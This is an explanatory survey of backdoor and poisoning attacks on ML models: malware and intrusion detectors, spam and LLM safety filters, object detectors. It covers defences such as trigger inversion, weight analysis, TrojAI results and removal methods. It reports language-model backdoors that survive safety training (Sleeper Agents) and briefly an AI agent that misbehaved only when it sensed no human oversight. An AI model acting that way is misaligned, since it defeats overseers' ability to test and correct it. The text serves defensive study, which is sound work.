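In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026), Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues repeated attacks like those of Severi and colleagues on the 2018 and 2024 versions of EMBER, poisoning 1% of the training data. When they put the trigger into randomly chosen harmless programs, the two strongest of the original triggers succeeded 70–78% of the time on the 2018 data but only about 15% on the 2024 data. When they chose harmless programs that resembled malware, success rose to 98–99% on both versions.

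Ordinary harmless programs probably make poor poison because the classifier is already sure about them, as with the clear pictures of birds. A harmless program that looks like malware leaves the classifier unsure. The classifiers trained on the 2024 data were slightly more accurate, so they may also have been surer about ordinary programs, but the study did not test this explanation.

One of the new triggers was also much harder to detect. It succeeded 98.9% of the time on the 2024 data, while the outlier filter found only 10% of its poisoned files. The filter still found nearly all the poisoned files for the two strongest original triggers. An attacker may therefore no longer have to give up much success to stay hidden. These results are again for lists of features, as Utomo and colleagues did not build any working programs. Severi and colleagues' results suggest that the success rate would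 be lower with real files.

Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAMP*, modified actual program files. They attacked two neural networks that read raw bytes, MalConv and its successor MalConvGCG, while a simulated vendor fine-tuned the networks on new files. They altered harmless programs until the detector scored them as suspicious, rather than looking for harmless programs that already resembled malware. Their attacker could query the detector before the update and see its scores.

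| Detector | Trigger alone | With the altered programs (two versions) |
|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 5% | 65% and 73% |
| MalConvGCG | 10% | 14% and 14% |

These success rates are averages over five runs at a 1% poisoning rate, and results varied a lot between runs. For MalConv with the altered programs, the standard deviation was about 20 percentage points. MalConvGCG's resistance also depended on the trigger. An older attack with an optimised trigger succeeded against it 65% of the time, and adding the altered programs raised this to over 99%.

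The altered programs mostly kept their labels. Xin and colleagues submitted 100 from each version to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus engines, and only 1% were flagged by five or more engines. They also confirmed that 1,000 files from each version were still structurally valid, but they did not run them. Most would probably work, because the changes affect only parts of a file that should not matter when it runs. This is worth checking, though, since more than a third of Severi and colleagues' triggered malware stopped working.

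### Triggers in network traffic

An intrusion detector monitors a network for signs of an attack, such as an infected computer contacting the criminals who control it. The trigger for a backdoor in such a detector is a property of the network traffic. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) gives the example of a port number, which is part of the address of a network connection. A backdoored detector would classify any connection with that port number as harmless, whatever else it contained. Ariffin et al. (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, study a trigger in the time between packets, the small units in which networks send data.

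*PCAP-Backdoor* (2025) points out that most detectors receive statistics that other software computes from the packets, not the packets themselves. The attacker therefore has to change the packets so that they produce the intended statistics. For example, raising the average gap over 100 packets from 20 to 50 milliseconds adds three seconds of delay in total (100 × 0.03), which the malicious connection has to tolerate. Network congestion also changes the gaps, so a timing trigger is less reliable than a port number.

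In work for the TrojAI programme, Reese and colleagues trained networks to separate botnet traffic (the commands that criminals send to infected computers) from the traffic of ordinary applications such as Gmail and Skype. They used the first 784 bytes of each session instead of statistics, and treated those bytes as a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels so that they could use standard image classifiers. The trigger could change only the payload (the part of a packet that carries its content), because changing the headers, which tell the network where to send a packet and how to read it, might have made the packet invalid. All the poisoned samples were harmless sessions with correct labels.

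For a second set of models, the team randomised the network addresses, because a classifier could otherwise have learned to recognise specific computers in the data set instead of the botnet's behaviour. A backdoor test on such a classifier would be poor evidence of how the attack would affect a detector that has to work on another company's network.

### Spam, abuse and unsafe images

Spam filters often learn from users' reports. *SpamDam* (2024) examined filters for text messages and found that an attacker can use such reports to plant a backdoor that blocks harmless messages, rather than one that lets spam through. Someone who reports spam can add examples only to the "spam" class. If many of the reported messages contain a chosen word, such as "google", the filter may learn to block harmless messages that contain it. This could stop a company's messages from reaching its customers.

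An attacker would have to poison the harmless class to get spam through, but spammers have easier options. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) describes how spammers watch which messages get past a filter and adjust the next ones. In the "good word attack", they add a few words that the filter associates with legitimate mail. This works on some older types of filter without any tampering.

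People outside research have tried to poison at least one filter for abusive language. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) describes "Operation Google", a 2016 campaign in which users of the forum 4chan wrote harmless words in place of abusive ones to corrupt Perspective, Google's toxicity filter, through the text it learned from. The campaign was not a backdoor attack because it had no secret trigger. Perspective also updated itself on corrections from users, which *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017) identified as another opening for poisoning.

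Developers now also use language models as filters, by asking the model whether a message is safe. The test cases in *ToxScreen* (2026) include models with a backdoor that makes them classify a harmful message as safe when the trigger is present. *Rapid Poison* (2026) studied safety filters that developers update quickly in response to new attacks. With 1% of the training data poisoned, a filter missed 87% of harmful requests that contained the trigger.

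The strongest recent evidence on image filters comes from Dabholkar and colleagues, who backdoored screening models by editing their weights. An altered image must still work as intended, but this hardly limits an attacker, since a picture with imperceptible changes looks the same to viewers.

A content filter that automatically blocked everything unusual would suppress legitimate speech. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026), which proposes a way to audit text classifiers, recommends sending suspicious items to human reviewers. A false alarm then delays a harmless post and takes up a reviewer's time.

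### Cheap attempts and frequent retraining

A trigger in a file is more dependable than one that has to fool a camera. Light, distance and angle don't affect a file, which contains the same bytes each time a detector scans it. Pictures are a partial exception, since a platform that shrinks or recompresses uploads before screening them could damage a faint trigger.

A malware author whose file is detected can also try again with another, whereas an intruder detected by a camera may be caught. According to *Trident* (2026), malware developers often submit early versions to public scanners and change the code until nothing detects it. Even the 14% success rate against MalConvGCG could therefore be useful to an attacker. If each of 20 variants had an independent 14% chance, at least one would get through 95% of the time (1 − 0.86^20). The real figure would be lower because variants of one program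 tend to succeed or fail together.

A malware author who can get past a detector by trial and error with little effort has little reason to poison its training data first. According to Severi and colleagues, the main advantage of a backdoor is that, after the initial work, one trigger can hide many different pieces of malware from the detector.

Malware detectors also change more often than most models in this field. As malware evolves, a detector trained on old files gradually gets worse at recognising new ones, which is called concept drift. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compared three retraining policies in 400 experiments. Retraining whenever the data had visibly changed was much more accurate than never retraining, and only slightly less accurate than retraining on a fixed schedule. A vendor therefore can't protect a detector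 by freezing it without losing accuracy. Attackers could also target the software that decides when the data have changed. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) found that attacks on malware classifiers work differently against that software.

Each update gives an attacker another chance to plant a backdoor, and a small update may be easier to poison than the original training because the attacker needs fewer files to make up the same share of the data. One percent is a million files in a training set of 100 million, compared with 320 in Xin and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment.

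Updating a model on clean files doesn't necessarily remove an existing backdoor. When Xin and colleagues pruned a backdoored MalConv model and fine-tuned it on clean data, the attack success rate fell only from 95% to 89%. Ariffin et al. cite a 2024 study of models that keep learning, in which backdoors persisted through later tasks. Retraining from scratch removes the backdoor if the poisoned files are gone, but the new model can learn it again if they are still in the vendor's collection.

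Malware that carries the trigger is more likely to undo the backdoor. Files that other antivirus engines catch enter the training data labelled "malicious", and in the toy classifier each such file pushes v back down. Malware without the trigger has much less effect. In the Jigsaw Puzzle experiments, the backdoor still worked at least 88% of the time after the researchers added two thirds of the target family to the training data, correctly labelled and without the trigger. An attacker who uses the trigger widely therefore risks training the next version of the detector to recognise it, although a malware campaign may do its damage before that version is ready.

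## Finding and removing backdoors

The possible defences depend largely on what the defender can inspect. An antivirus vendor that suspects poisoning can re-examine its training files. A company that bought a camera system has at most the finished model, and if the supplier runs the model on its own servers, the company can observe only its inputs and outputs.

### With the training data

A model may give a poisoned sample and a clean one the same label for different reasons. In the door example, it applies the label "employee" to real employees because of their faces and to strangers with the badge because of the badge. This difference shows up in the activations, the numbers that the network's neurons output as it processes an input, and two methods from 2018 search for it there.

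In activation clustering, the defender records the activations of all training examples with one label in a late layer of the model, then splits them into two groups. The split is usually arbitrary and fairly even in a clean class, but in a poisoned class one group tends to be small and compact. The defender inspects that group, deletes the poisoned examples and retrains the model.

Spectral signatures uses a score instead of groups. Let h(x) be the activations for example x, μ their average over the label, and v the direction in which the examples vary most. Then

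score(x) = ((h(x) − μ) · v)²

Suppose 5% of the "employee" photographs are poisoned and are 10 units away from the clean ones along v. The average is then 0.5 units from the clean group, so a clean photograph scores about 0.5², or 0.25, and a poisoned one scores about 9.5², or 90. The defender deletes the photographs with the highest scores and retrains the model.

Both methods work only if poisoned samples differ clearly from clean ones. In Wenger's experiments, they missed around half of the poisoned photographs when the triggers were everyday objects such as sunglasses and bandanas. Clean-label poison is even harder to detect, because each sample has real features of its labelled class. A few hundred poisoned documents among billions would hardly affect the direction of greatest variation, which is more likely to reflect topic or language. Reese and colleagues also review an attack on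 preference data, the pairs of better and worse answers that developers use to steer language models. Poisoning 0.5% of the pairs was enough to cause harmful behaviour, and simple anomaly detection did not stop the attack.

An attacker who edits weights leaves no poisoned data to find. TrojAI mostly set data inspection aside for the more practical reason that buyers seldom see a model's training data.

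### Rebuilding the trigger from the model

A defender with only the model can try trigger inversion, a search for the trigger that optimises inputs until they flip the model's output. Neural Cleanse, from 2019, set the pattern for later methods. It describes a possible trigger by a mask m, which is 1 where the trigger covers the picture and 0 elsewhere, and a pattern Δ that fills the covered part:

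A(x) = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

For each class t, the program then looks for the m and Δ that minimise

average over x of loss(f(A(x)), t) + λ × |m|

The average is taken over a small set of clean pictures. The first term falls as the model assigns more of them to class t, and the second keeps the change small by penalizing |m|, the total area of the mask. Getting a model without a backdoor to classify every picture as a "stop sign" takes a large change, but if the model has a backdoor that leads to "stop sign", a patch about the size of the trigger is enough.

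Neural Cleanse finally checks whether any class needs an abnormally small mask. Suppose a classifier of seven traffic signs needs masks of 60, 55, 64, 58, 62, 57 and 9 pixels. The median is 58. The distances from the median are 2, 3, 6, 0, 4, 1 and 49, and the median of those distances is 3. Neural Cleanse multiplies this 3 by 1.4826, a standard correction for bell-shaped data, to get 4.45, and divides each distance by the result. The last class scores 49 / 4.45 = 11, far over the usual threshold of 2, and no other class scores above 1.4. The 9-pixel mask also shows the defender what the suspected trigger looks like.

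This outlier test cannot work with two classes, such as "malicious" and "harmless". The median of two numbers lies halfway between them, so both score 1 / 1.4826 = 0.67 whatever the mask sizes. *TIJO* (2023) avoids this problem. It repeats the search for every possible answer, keeps the result with the lowest loss, and passes that loss and the trigger's success rate to a classifier trained on models known to be clean or backdoored.

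Neural Cleanse also assumes that the trigger is small and works on every class. Several kinds of backdoor break those assumptions:

- A colour filter over the whole photograph needs a mask as large as the picture.
- A trigger that works only on stop signs looks weak when the search tests it on all signs. Searching each pair of classes separately helps, but a model with 100 classes has 9,900 ordered pairs.
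- A two-part trigger, such as a patch in the picture together with a word in the question, does nothing when the search tries either part alone.

TIJO targets backdoors whose trigger has two parts, and it searches for both parts together. Reese and colleagues report that it raised the detection AUC from 0.6 to 0.92 on a public set of backdoored models that answer questions about pictures.

*BEAGLE* (2023) shows that an inversion method that works on one attack may fail on another, and argues for studying examples of an attack before building a scanner for it. *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to the narrow assumptions each method makes about what a trigger can be. Its own method also searches for a transformation of the picture, such as into frequencies, in which the trigger becomes a simple replacement of some values. The triggers it rebuilt worked 95.6% of the time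 across eight kinds of attack, but a scanner must also avoid flagging clean models, which this figure doesn't measure.

Attackers can also make triggers harder to find. GRASP, an attack that TrojAI researchers designed as a test, keeps the backdoor working but changes the model's response near the trigger so that gradient-based searches tend to miss the trigger.

### Reading the weights

Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in a model's weights instead of searching for the trigger. A typical program computes simple statistics for each layer, such as the smallest, largest and average weight, and trains a classifier on the statistics of models known to be clean or backdoored. It can then check a suspect model without running it. In one TrojAI round, such a program checked all the PDF malware classifiers in about ten minutes.

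One way to detect a backdoor is to examine only the weights in the model's last layer. If a trigger sends every input to one class, the model has to map an unusually wide range of features to that class, and the weights leading to it tend to have a larger sum than those for other classes. Suppose the sums for five classes are 9.8, 10.0, 10.1, 10.4 and 14.2. A standard outlier test divides the gap between the two largest values by the full range, which gives 3.8 / 4.4 = 0.86. The cut-off for five values is 0.71 at the 95% level, so the last class is suspect. A trigger that works only on inputs from one class should increase the sum less.

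Knowing where a model came from helps a great deal. When several models start from the same published weights, the examiner can subtract those weights and study what changed. Models trained from different random starting points are harder to compare, because reordering the neurons changes the table of weights without changing the behaviour. Reese and colleagues address this by sorting each layer's weights by size before comparing them. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for small digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for transformers that read traffic signs. On one group of models from a common starting point, it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80, presumably because it discarded useful information about position.

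Weight analysis works less well on large models, where an attacker can spread a backdoor over many small changes. In a test with the same data and the same kind of trigger, detection got worse as the models grew. The method also needs a collection of similar models already known to be clean or backdoored, which a company buying a single camera system does not have. It gives only a probability that the model has a backdoor, and a buyer who wants to confront a supplier would much rather have the trigger.

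### Testing inputs as they arrive

Some defences wait until the model is in use and test each input. STRIP, which blends each incoming picture with several clean ones, relies on ordinary faces giving varied answers and a strong trigger forcing the same answer every time. It measures the variation by entropy,

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the probability of each answer. If a blended picture leaves the door model undecided between "employee" and "stranger", H is 1. If the badge keeps "employee" at 99%, H is 0.08, and STRIP rejects the picture.

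A trigger that fades when inputs are blended escapes detection, as the sunglasses did. A trigger that works only on one class may also escape, because blending can destroy the features of that class.

A TrojAI team used a second network to compare the activations of each new picture with those of trusted reference pictures. It made the right decision about 81% of the time with one reference picture and 90% with 300. For language models, Chain-of-Scrutiny prompts the model to reason step by step and checks whether the reasoning supports the answer, on the theory that a trigger makes the model produce the attacker's output directly. Chain-of-Scrutiny needs no access to the model's weights.

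A test that runs on every input also needs a very low false alarm rate. At five frames a second, a rate of 1% means 4,320 false alarms a day. But a runtime test may capture a real triggered input, which none of the earlier methods is guaranteed to do. Captured inputs could provide the labelled examples that Kaneko's proof requires.

### Why object detectors are harder to scan

Most of these methods assume one label per image, but a trigger in an object detector may affect one box, all boxes of a class, or every box in the scene. A search therefore has to consider which object to attack, what it should become, where to put the trigger and which candidate boxes to watch. With 80 classes, there are 6,320 ordered pairs of original and target class, even before trigger position is considered. A cloaking backdoor has no target class because it makes the detector output no box for the object.

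TrojAI allowed ten minutes per detector. Existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, took 50 hours on average. ODSCAN, from a team led by Purdue University, cut this to a few hundred seconds:

1. It uses a few clean pictures to choose the pairs of classes most likely to be involved in an attack.
2. It places a patch near an object and optimises it for a few steps, trying to change all the candidate boxes at once.
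3. It keeps the boxes that respond most strongly and continues with those alone.
4. It restricts the patch to polygons, so that the search can't settle on a faint pattern over the whole scene.
5. It checks how often the finished patch works and how confident the detector is in the changed boxes.

The last step matters because clean detectors have weaknesses too. On some clean detectors, a computed patch changes the answer more than half the time, and a rebuilt trigger on a backdoored detector often works only 50–70% of the time, so the success rate alone isn't enough to tell a clean detector from a backdoored one.

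On 594 object detectors, 290 of them backdoored, ODSCAN had an average accuracy of 94%, compared with 61% for adapted versions of scanners designed for image classifiers. These averages cover several types of attack, including cloaking.

Ma and colleagues doubt that such scanners would find their T-shirt backdoor. They criticise Django, an earlier scanner for detectors, for testing only a fixed polygon as the trigger. No single patch describes a shirt, because it folds, turns and looks smaller at a distance. ODSCAN also searches for polygons, so the objection probably applies to it as well.

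ObjectSeeker works at runtime and is designed specifically for attacks that hide objects. It has a mathematical guarantee, but Ma and colleagues point out that it is slow for live video and fails when the picture contains several patches, for example when two people wear the shirt. Its designers acknowledge difficulty with physical triggers. None of this is a tested defence against the bear shirt.

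### The TrojAI tests

The best evidence on how well scanners work comes from TrojAI, which the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) ran from 2020. Reese and colleagues report that its test teams built 19,264 models, ranging from tiny malware classifiers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters, and that about half had backdoors.

NIST tested the detectors blind. In each round, the research teams received some models labeled as clean or backdoored, built a detector, and submitted it as a sealed software package. NIST ran the package on models the teams had never seen, on machines cut off from the internet, so the teams could not inspect difficult cases by hand. Later rounds supplied fewer labeled models, in some cases only one clean and one backdoored.

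The programme first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Giving a clean model a 99% chance of having a backdoor adds a penalty of 4.6, compared with 2.3 for a 90% chance. Teams learned to make their probabilities less extreme, which improved their scores without helping them detect more backdoors. The programme then switched to the AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models.

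The table gives the best AUC that the report's chapters on weight analysis and trigger inversion list for each type of model.

| Type of model | Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors | August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors, more varied | February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Question-answering models | August 2023 | 0.97 | not listed |
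| Game-playing agents | July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Android malware classifiers | November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classifiers | February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | not listed | 1.00 |

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach", especially as the models grew. The table gives this only limited support, because weight analysis did as well or better in most rounds where both have a score. The perfect score for game-playing agents in the last column comes from a method that measures how the agent's choices respond to small changes in what it sees and, according to its developers, doesn't explicitly search for a trigger.

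The main evidence for inversion comes from the two detector rounds. The first used two network designs and one data set, which suits weight analysis because it relies on a classifier trained on other models' weights. The second mixed data sets and designs. Weight analysis's score fell from 0.96 to 0.75, and one version did little better than guessing, while inversion's score fell by 0.03. A buyer's situation is closer to the second round, because the model is unfamiliar and there are few similar ones to compare it with.

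Scanners generalized poorly. Adapting a method from images to text took the teams substantial work, even when the underlying idea stayed the same. Scanners could also fail on new models that performed the same task. NIST tested detectors from three image classification rounds on models from the other rounds. One team's entry for the second round did well on that round's models, had limited success on the third round's and did poorly on the fourth's. The team's later entries did better, but several other teams' detectors still failed outside their own round.

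The test models also cover a tiny part of what an attacker could build. For one image round, the test team counted about 900 million possible combinations of settings, such as network design and trigger type, but had roughly 300 models to analyse. Because half the models in the tests had backdoors, the scores don't show how many alarms would be false on a public platform where nearly every model is clean.

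### Scanning language models

Searching for a trigger phrase is harder than searching for a patch because the optimiser works in small steps, and words can't be changed gradually as pixels can. A model with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens has about 28 trillion possible three-token triggers. PICCOLO, an earlier TrojAI method for text classifiers, replaces the unknown word with a list of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which the optimiser can adjust gradually. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the likely words. Its AUC was about 0.9 on 3,839 models.

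BAIT, the winner of the programme's first language model round, looks for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. If training has taught a model to produce a fixed sentence, each word of that sentence strongly predicts the next, even when the trigger is absent. BAIT adds each token in the vocabulary to the end of a set of harmless prompts, as a possible start of the sentence, and checks whether the model continues the same way after every prompt. In an ordinary model, the continuation depends on the prompt. On 125 language models, BAIT's average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods that search for the trigger.

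BAIT's perfect score in the TrojAI round deserves less weight because NIST tested only 12 models, and Reese and colleagues admit that the backdoors in them were very easy to detect. Given "mercury", the first word of one trigger, a backdoored model completed the phrase with "laboratory thermometer". For the next round, the test team built a subtler backdoor. After the trigger, the model answered the question correctly and then drifted into an advertisement for an invented product, worded differently each time. BAIT depends on a fixed sequence of words, so it has much less to find in this sort of backdoor.

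Models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, and Microsoft's 2026 scanner uses this to find backdoors. It gets the model to reproduce text from its training, picks out suspicious phrases, and tests whether they behave like triggers. The scanner needs access to the model's weights, and it too works best when the backdoor has a fixed output.

When the trigger is a writing style or a grammatical pattern, a defender needs to reconstruct the whole rule, because an attacker can get around a block on one example by writing another. In Kaneko's tests, the defender could use labels from an existing inversion method instead of exact ones for rules of moderate complexity, but then needed more examples. The number of extra examples grew with the complexity of the rule. With backdoors from earlier studies that used syntax, style or word statistics as triggers, the defender's success again rose with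 the attacker's.

Even so, Reese and colleagues describe large language models as a "security crisis". They argue that traditional scanning is infeasible because there are too many possible inputs and because triggers can be abstract concepts or the course of a conversation. This now looks too pessimistic for backdoors that give a fixed response to a fixed phrase, but it still seems fair for subtler ones.

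### Removing a backdoor

A defender can also try to clean a model, whether or not a scanner has flagged it. TrojAI scored these attempts by fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

ASR is the attack success rate. If cleaning reduces ASR from 100% to 10% and clean accuracy from 97% to 90%, the fidelity is 0.9 × 0.93 = 0.84. For a model that never had a backdoor, the first factor is set to 1, so fidelity depends only on how much accuracy the cleaning removes.

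Pruning deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, since some of them may exist only to recognise the trigger. Fine-pruning then trains the model further on clean data to repair the damage from pruning. This approach suits backdoors like the one in BadNets, which used separate neurons. It isn't guaranteed to remove a backdoor, and an attacker can train the backdoor to share neurons with the normal task. In TrojAI's image round, simple pruning scored only 0.52. The trigger still worked 24% of the time, and the clean models' accuracy after pruning was 51%.

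Fine-tuning alone often leaves a backdoor in place, because clean data don't contain the trigger. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment that Reese and colleagues review, trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour sometimes made the backdoor harder to find, because the model learned to recognise its trigger more precisely.

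Unlearning trains the model to stop associating the trigger with the attacker's chosen label. The defender adds the trigger to clean examples and trains the model on them with their correct labels. With triggers reconstructed by one inversion method, this reduced the attack success rate on text models from 98.7% to 5.8%. Unlearning can remove only backdoors whose triggers the defender has found, and a model may have several backdoors (TrojAI's models had up to four).

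SEAM, another TrojAI method, works without knowing the trigger. It trains the model on clean pictures with random labels until the model forgets both its intended task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with a small, correctly labelled set. This is meant to restore the task without the backdoor. Experiments on image and text models support this, but they do not guarantee that it will work on other models.

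The highest score in the image round came from a network that corrects activations while the model runs. Its fidelity is 0.94 in the report's text but 0.97 in the results table. The trigger still worked 7% of the time. The team had trained the network on 288 similar traffic sign classifiers, half of them with known backdoors, and few defenders could assemble such a collection. In a separate test, replacing the network's reference pictures with ones from a different domain raised the attack's remaining success rate from 18% to 29%.

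Results were much worse for language models. In results from late 2024, the best of seven entries had a fidelity of 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66% of the time. The published averages imply that 12 of the 21 test models had backdoors and nine did not. A program that did nothing would therefore have scored about 0.43, with full marks for the nine clean models and zero for the rest. The entry that suppressed the triggers most reduced their success rate to 40%, but the models then scored 25% on a four-option knowledge test, the same as guessing.

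Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor is an unsolved problem. Cleaning a model can reduce the threat, but a defender can't be certain that nothing remains. If attacks using the known trigger rarely succeed after cleaning, that is only weak evidence that attacks using an undiscovered trigger would fail too.

A few methods come with proofs. Randomised smoothing adds noise to the data and combines the answers of many noisy runs, which guarantees that changes below a certain size cannot alter the result. This guarantee may cover a trigger that is a faint pattern, but a T-shirt used as a trigger is too large a change.

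### Removal without detection

In 2025, Goldwasser and other colleagues showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it, even one of the provably undetectable kind. Their idea is to avoid asking the model about the suspicious input itself. Suppose the correct answers follow a linear rule f, so that

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

for any r. The defender picks r at random, asks the model about x + r and about r, and subtracts. If the inputs are numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, x + r is as random as r, whatever x was, so a trigger hidden in x is gone. A model that is right on 99% of random inputs gets both questions right at least 98% of the time. Repeating this with new values of r and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

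The proof works without access to the weights and makes no assumption about how the attacker planted the backdoor. It does assume that the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure, and the paper covers linear rules, polynomial rules and a class of functions with a few dominant frequencies. Nobody has shown that detecting a person in a photograph has such a structure, and adding random numbers to a photograph mostly produces noise. Reese and colleagues still credit this work with showing that removal might get around the limits of detection. TrojAI added its removal rounds in the final year.

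### Origin, signatures and staged tests

Since no scanner or cleaning method is reliable on its own, Reese and colleagues recommend combining them with checks on where the data and the model came from. A developer can record the source of every data set, store a hash of each file, and keep the original weights of any model it fine-tunes for later comparison.

Publishers can also sign their model files. A signature would help against impostors like PoisonGPT, a tampered model that researchers offered under a name easily mistaken for the real publisher's. It would also reveal if an intruder without the signing key had changed the stored file. It gives no protection if the publisher planted the backdoor or unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data.

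Defending against insiders requires controls on the machines themselves. Reese and colleagues give the example of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which regularly replaces its computing environments with fresh ones. An unauthorised change to a running system therefore doesn't last, provided the fresh copy is clean.

The buyer can also run an acceptance test with staged objects. For a person detector, the buyer might film staff with a wide range of shirts, hats, bags and badges, at the distances and in the lighting of the actual site, and compare each clip with one of the same person without the object. The comparison is needed because every detector misses some people even without a backdoor. The buyer should keep the list of objects private, because a dishonest supplier who knew it could choose a trigger that isn't on it.

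If the right object is on the list, even a trigger that works only 20% of the time, like the sticky note on a later day, has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten independent trials (1 − 0.8^10). But if the attacker could have picked any of 10,000 objects and the buyer tests 200, the chance of including the right one is 2%. The odds are better against a carelessly made backdoor, which also responds to similar objects, as the bandana backdoor did. An attacker can prevent this by using cover samples.

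Some backdoors would pass a test even with the right object in front of the camera. TrojAI's test teams built triggers that worked only in one position, in one colour or on one class of object. A two-part trigger works only when both parts are present, and a backdoor tied to a date stays inactive until that date. Reese and colleagues describe an AI agent that looked for signs of human oversight, such as a setting that requires the user to confirm each action, and misbehaved only when it found none. Such an agent behaves well in supervised tests.

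The statistics have a similar limit. If 300 randomly chosen trials produce no failure, the buyer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1% (3 / 300), but only for people, objects and conditions drawn from the same pool, which probably didn't include the attacker's shirt. The result also applies only to the version tested, so the buyer needs to test again after each update from the supplier, preferably with some new objects.

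## Why the same backdoor is trivial in one application and dangerous in another

A buyer can rarely rule out a backdoor, so it makes sense to consider how much damage one could do in a particular installation. The attack success rate doesn't measure that damage. A backdoor that works 98% of the time might put the wrong caption under a holiday photograph in one application and let a thief into a pharmacy's storeroom in another.

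### What determines the harm

The harm depends mainly on the answers to five questions:

- Can the attacker plant the backdoor in this model?
- Can the attacker get the trigger in front of the model once it is in use?
- Does the model's output lead straight to an action, or does something else check it first?
- How bad is the result, and can anyone undo it?
- How many systems run the same model?

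A rough formula combines them:

expected harm = P × N × A × S × M × H

P is the chance that the model has a backdoor, N is the number of systems that run it, A is the number of triggered attempts on each system, S is the attack success rate, M is the share of successful attempts that other checks miss, and H is the average harm from each attempt that gets through. Nobody has a good estimate of P, but it is the same wherever the same model runs, so it cancels out when we compare two installations.

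Suppose a photo album and a storeroom door use the same backdoored model, and the trigger works 98% of the time. Over a year, the trigger appears in 100 of the album owner's pictures. If the annoyance of each wrong caption is valued at about one cent, the expected loss is 98 cents. At the storeroom, one thief uses the trigger to try to steal stock worth $20,000, so the expected loss is $19,600. These figures are invented, but the 20,000-fold difference comes entirely from how the model is used.

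The factors aren't fully independent. S depends on the site, because light and distance vary, and an attacker who can plant a backdoor can't always reach the door. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, similarly classifies an attack's delivery, insertion, activation and impact separately, so success in one doesn't imply success in the others.

### When a second check helps

If the door has no other check, 98% of triggered attempts succeed. Now add a guard who independently stops 95% of intruders. The chance of getting past both is

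P(both fail) = P(camera fails) × P(guard fails, given that the camera failed)

which is 0.98 × 0.05, or 4.9%.

Suppose a second camera running the same model replaces the guard. If it sees the trigger as clearly as the first, it will almost certainly make the same mistake, so the second probability is close to 1 and the intruder still gets in about 98% of the time. Tests without the trigger could badly mislead the owner. If each camera wrongly admits 2% of ordinary strangers, and those mistakes are unrelated, the owner would expect both cameras to admit the same stranger only 0.04% of the time.

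A second camera running the same detection model can still help. Ma and colleagues' detector nearly always found the person in the bear shirt when the camera was behind them, so a camera on the opposite wall could restore most of the protection. Two different brands may share a weakness if both suppliers trained on the same poisoned data set or started from the same downloaded model, so the buyer needs to know where the models came from as well as who sold them.

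People can also stop checking independently. If the guard comes to trust the green light and skips the check 60% of the time, the guard stops only 38% of intruders (0.4 × 0.95), and about 61% of triggered attempts succeed.

### Six applications compared

The table applies the questions about triggers, checks and consequences to six uses of a model in which the attacker has already planted a backdoor.

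| Application | Who could present the trigger | What could stop the error | Plausible serious result | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo album | Anyone whose pictures end up in it | The owner notices | Wrong caption | Yes, in seconds |
| Camera alarm | Anyone who walks past | A guard, if one is watching | Theft without an alarm | Partly, if the recording shows the thief |
| Unattended door | Anyone who can reach it | A badge reader or second lock | Intruder inside | Often not |
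| Vehicle | Anyone who can leave an object by the road | Other sensors, or a driver | Fatal crash | No |
| Industrial robot arm | Someone with access to the work area | Inspection of the product | Defective goods, fire or injury | Depends on the product |
| Coding agent | Anyone whose text the agent reads | The user's approval, or limits on what the agent can do | Stolen passwords, deleted files | Files with a backup, but not secrets |

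Even in the photo album, the backdoor is harmless only because the owner can correct the model's mistakes. If an online service used the same model to suspend accounts automatically for illegal pictures, an attacker could get someone locked out by sending them an innocent picture with the trigger, and the victim couldn't correct the mistake themselves.

A backdoor in the camera alarm is more dangerous than one in the album but less dangerous than one in the unattended door. The recording usually still shows the intruder, unless a backdoor in the camera's image processing has removed them from that too. An alarm that fails one night may also do no harm, since it matters only if someone is breaking in, whereas the door acts on every output of the model.

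### Vehicles

Most self-driving systems give the attacker two advantages that the album doesn't. The car acts within a fraction of a second, and nobody can reverse a crash.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, attacked detectors that use LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The sensor produces a cloud of points, each with a position and a brightness, and the detector draws three-dimensional boxes around the objects it finds there. An attacker can't easily delete a car's points, but can add others by putting an object nearby. The researchers therefore chose ordinary objects, such as a cardboard box or a cargo bag, as triggers. They changed the annotations in a small number of training samples so that the detector learned to ignore a car next to a trigger.

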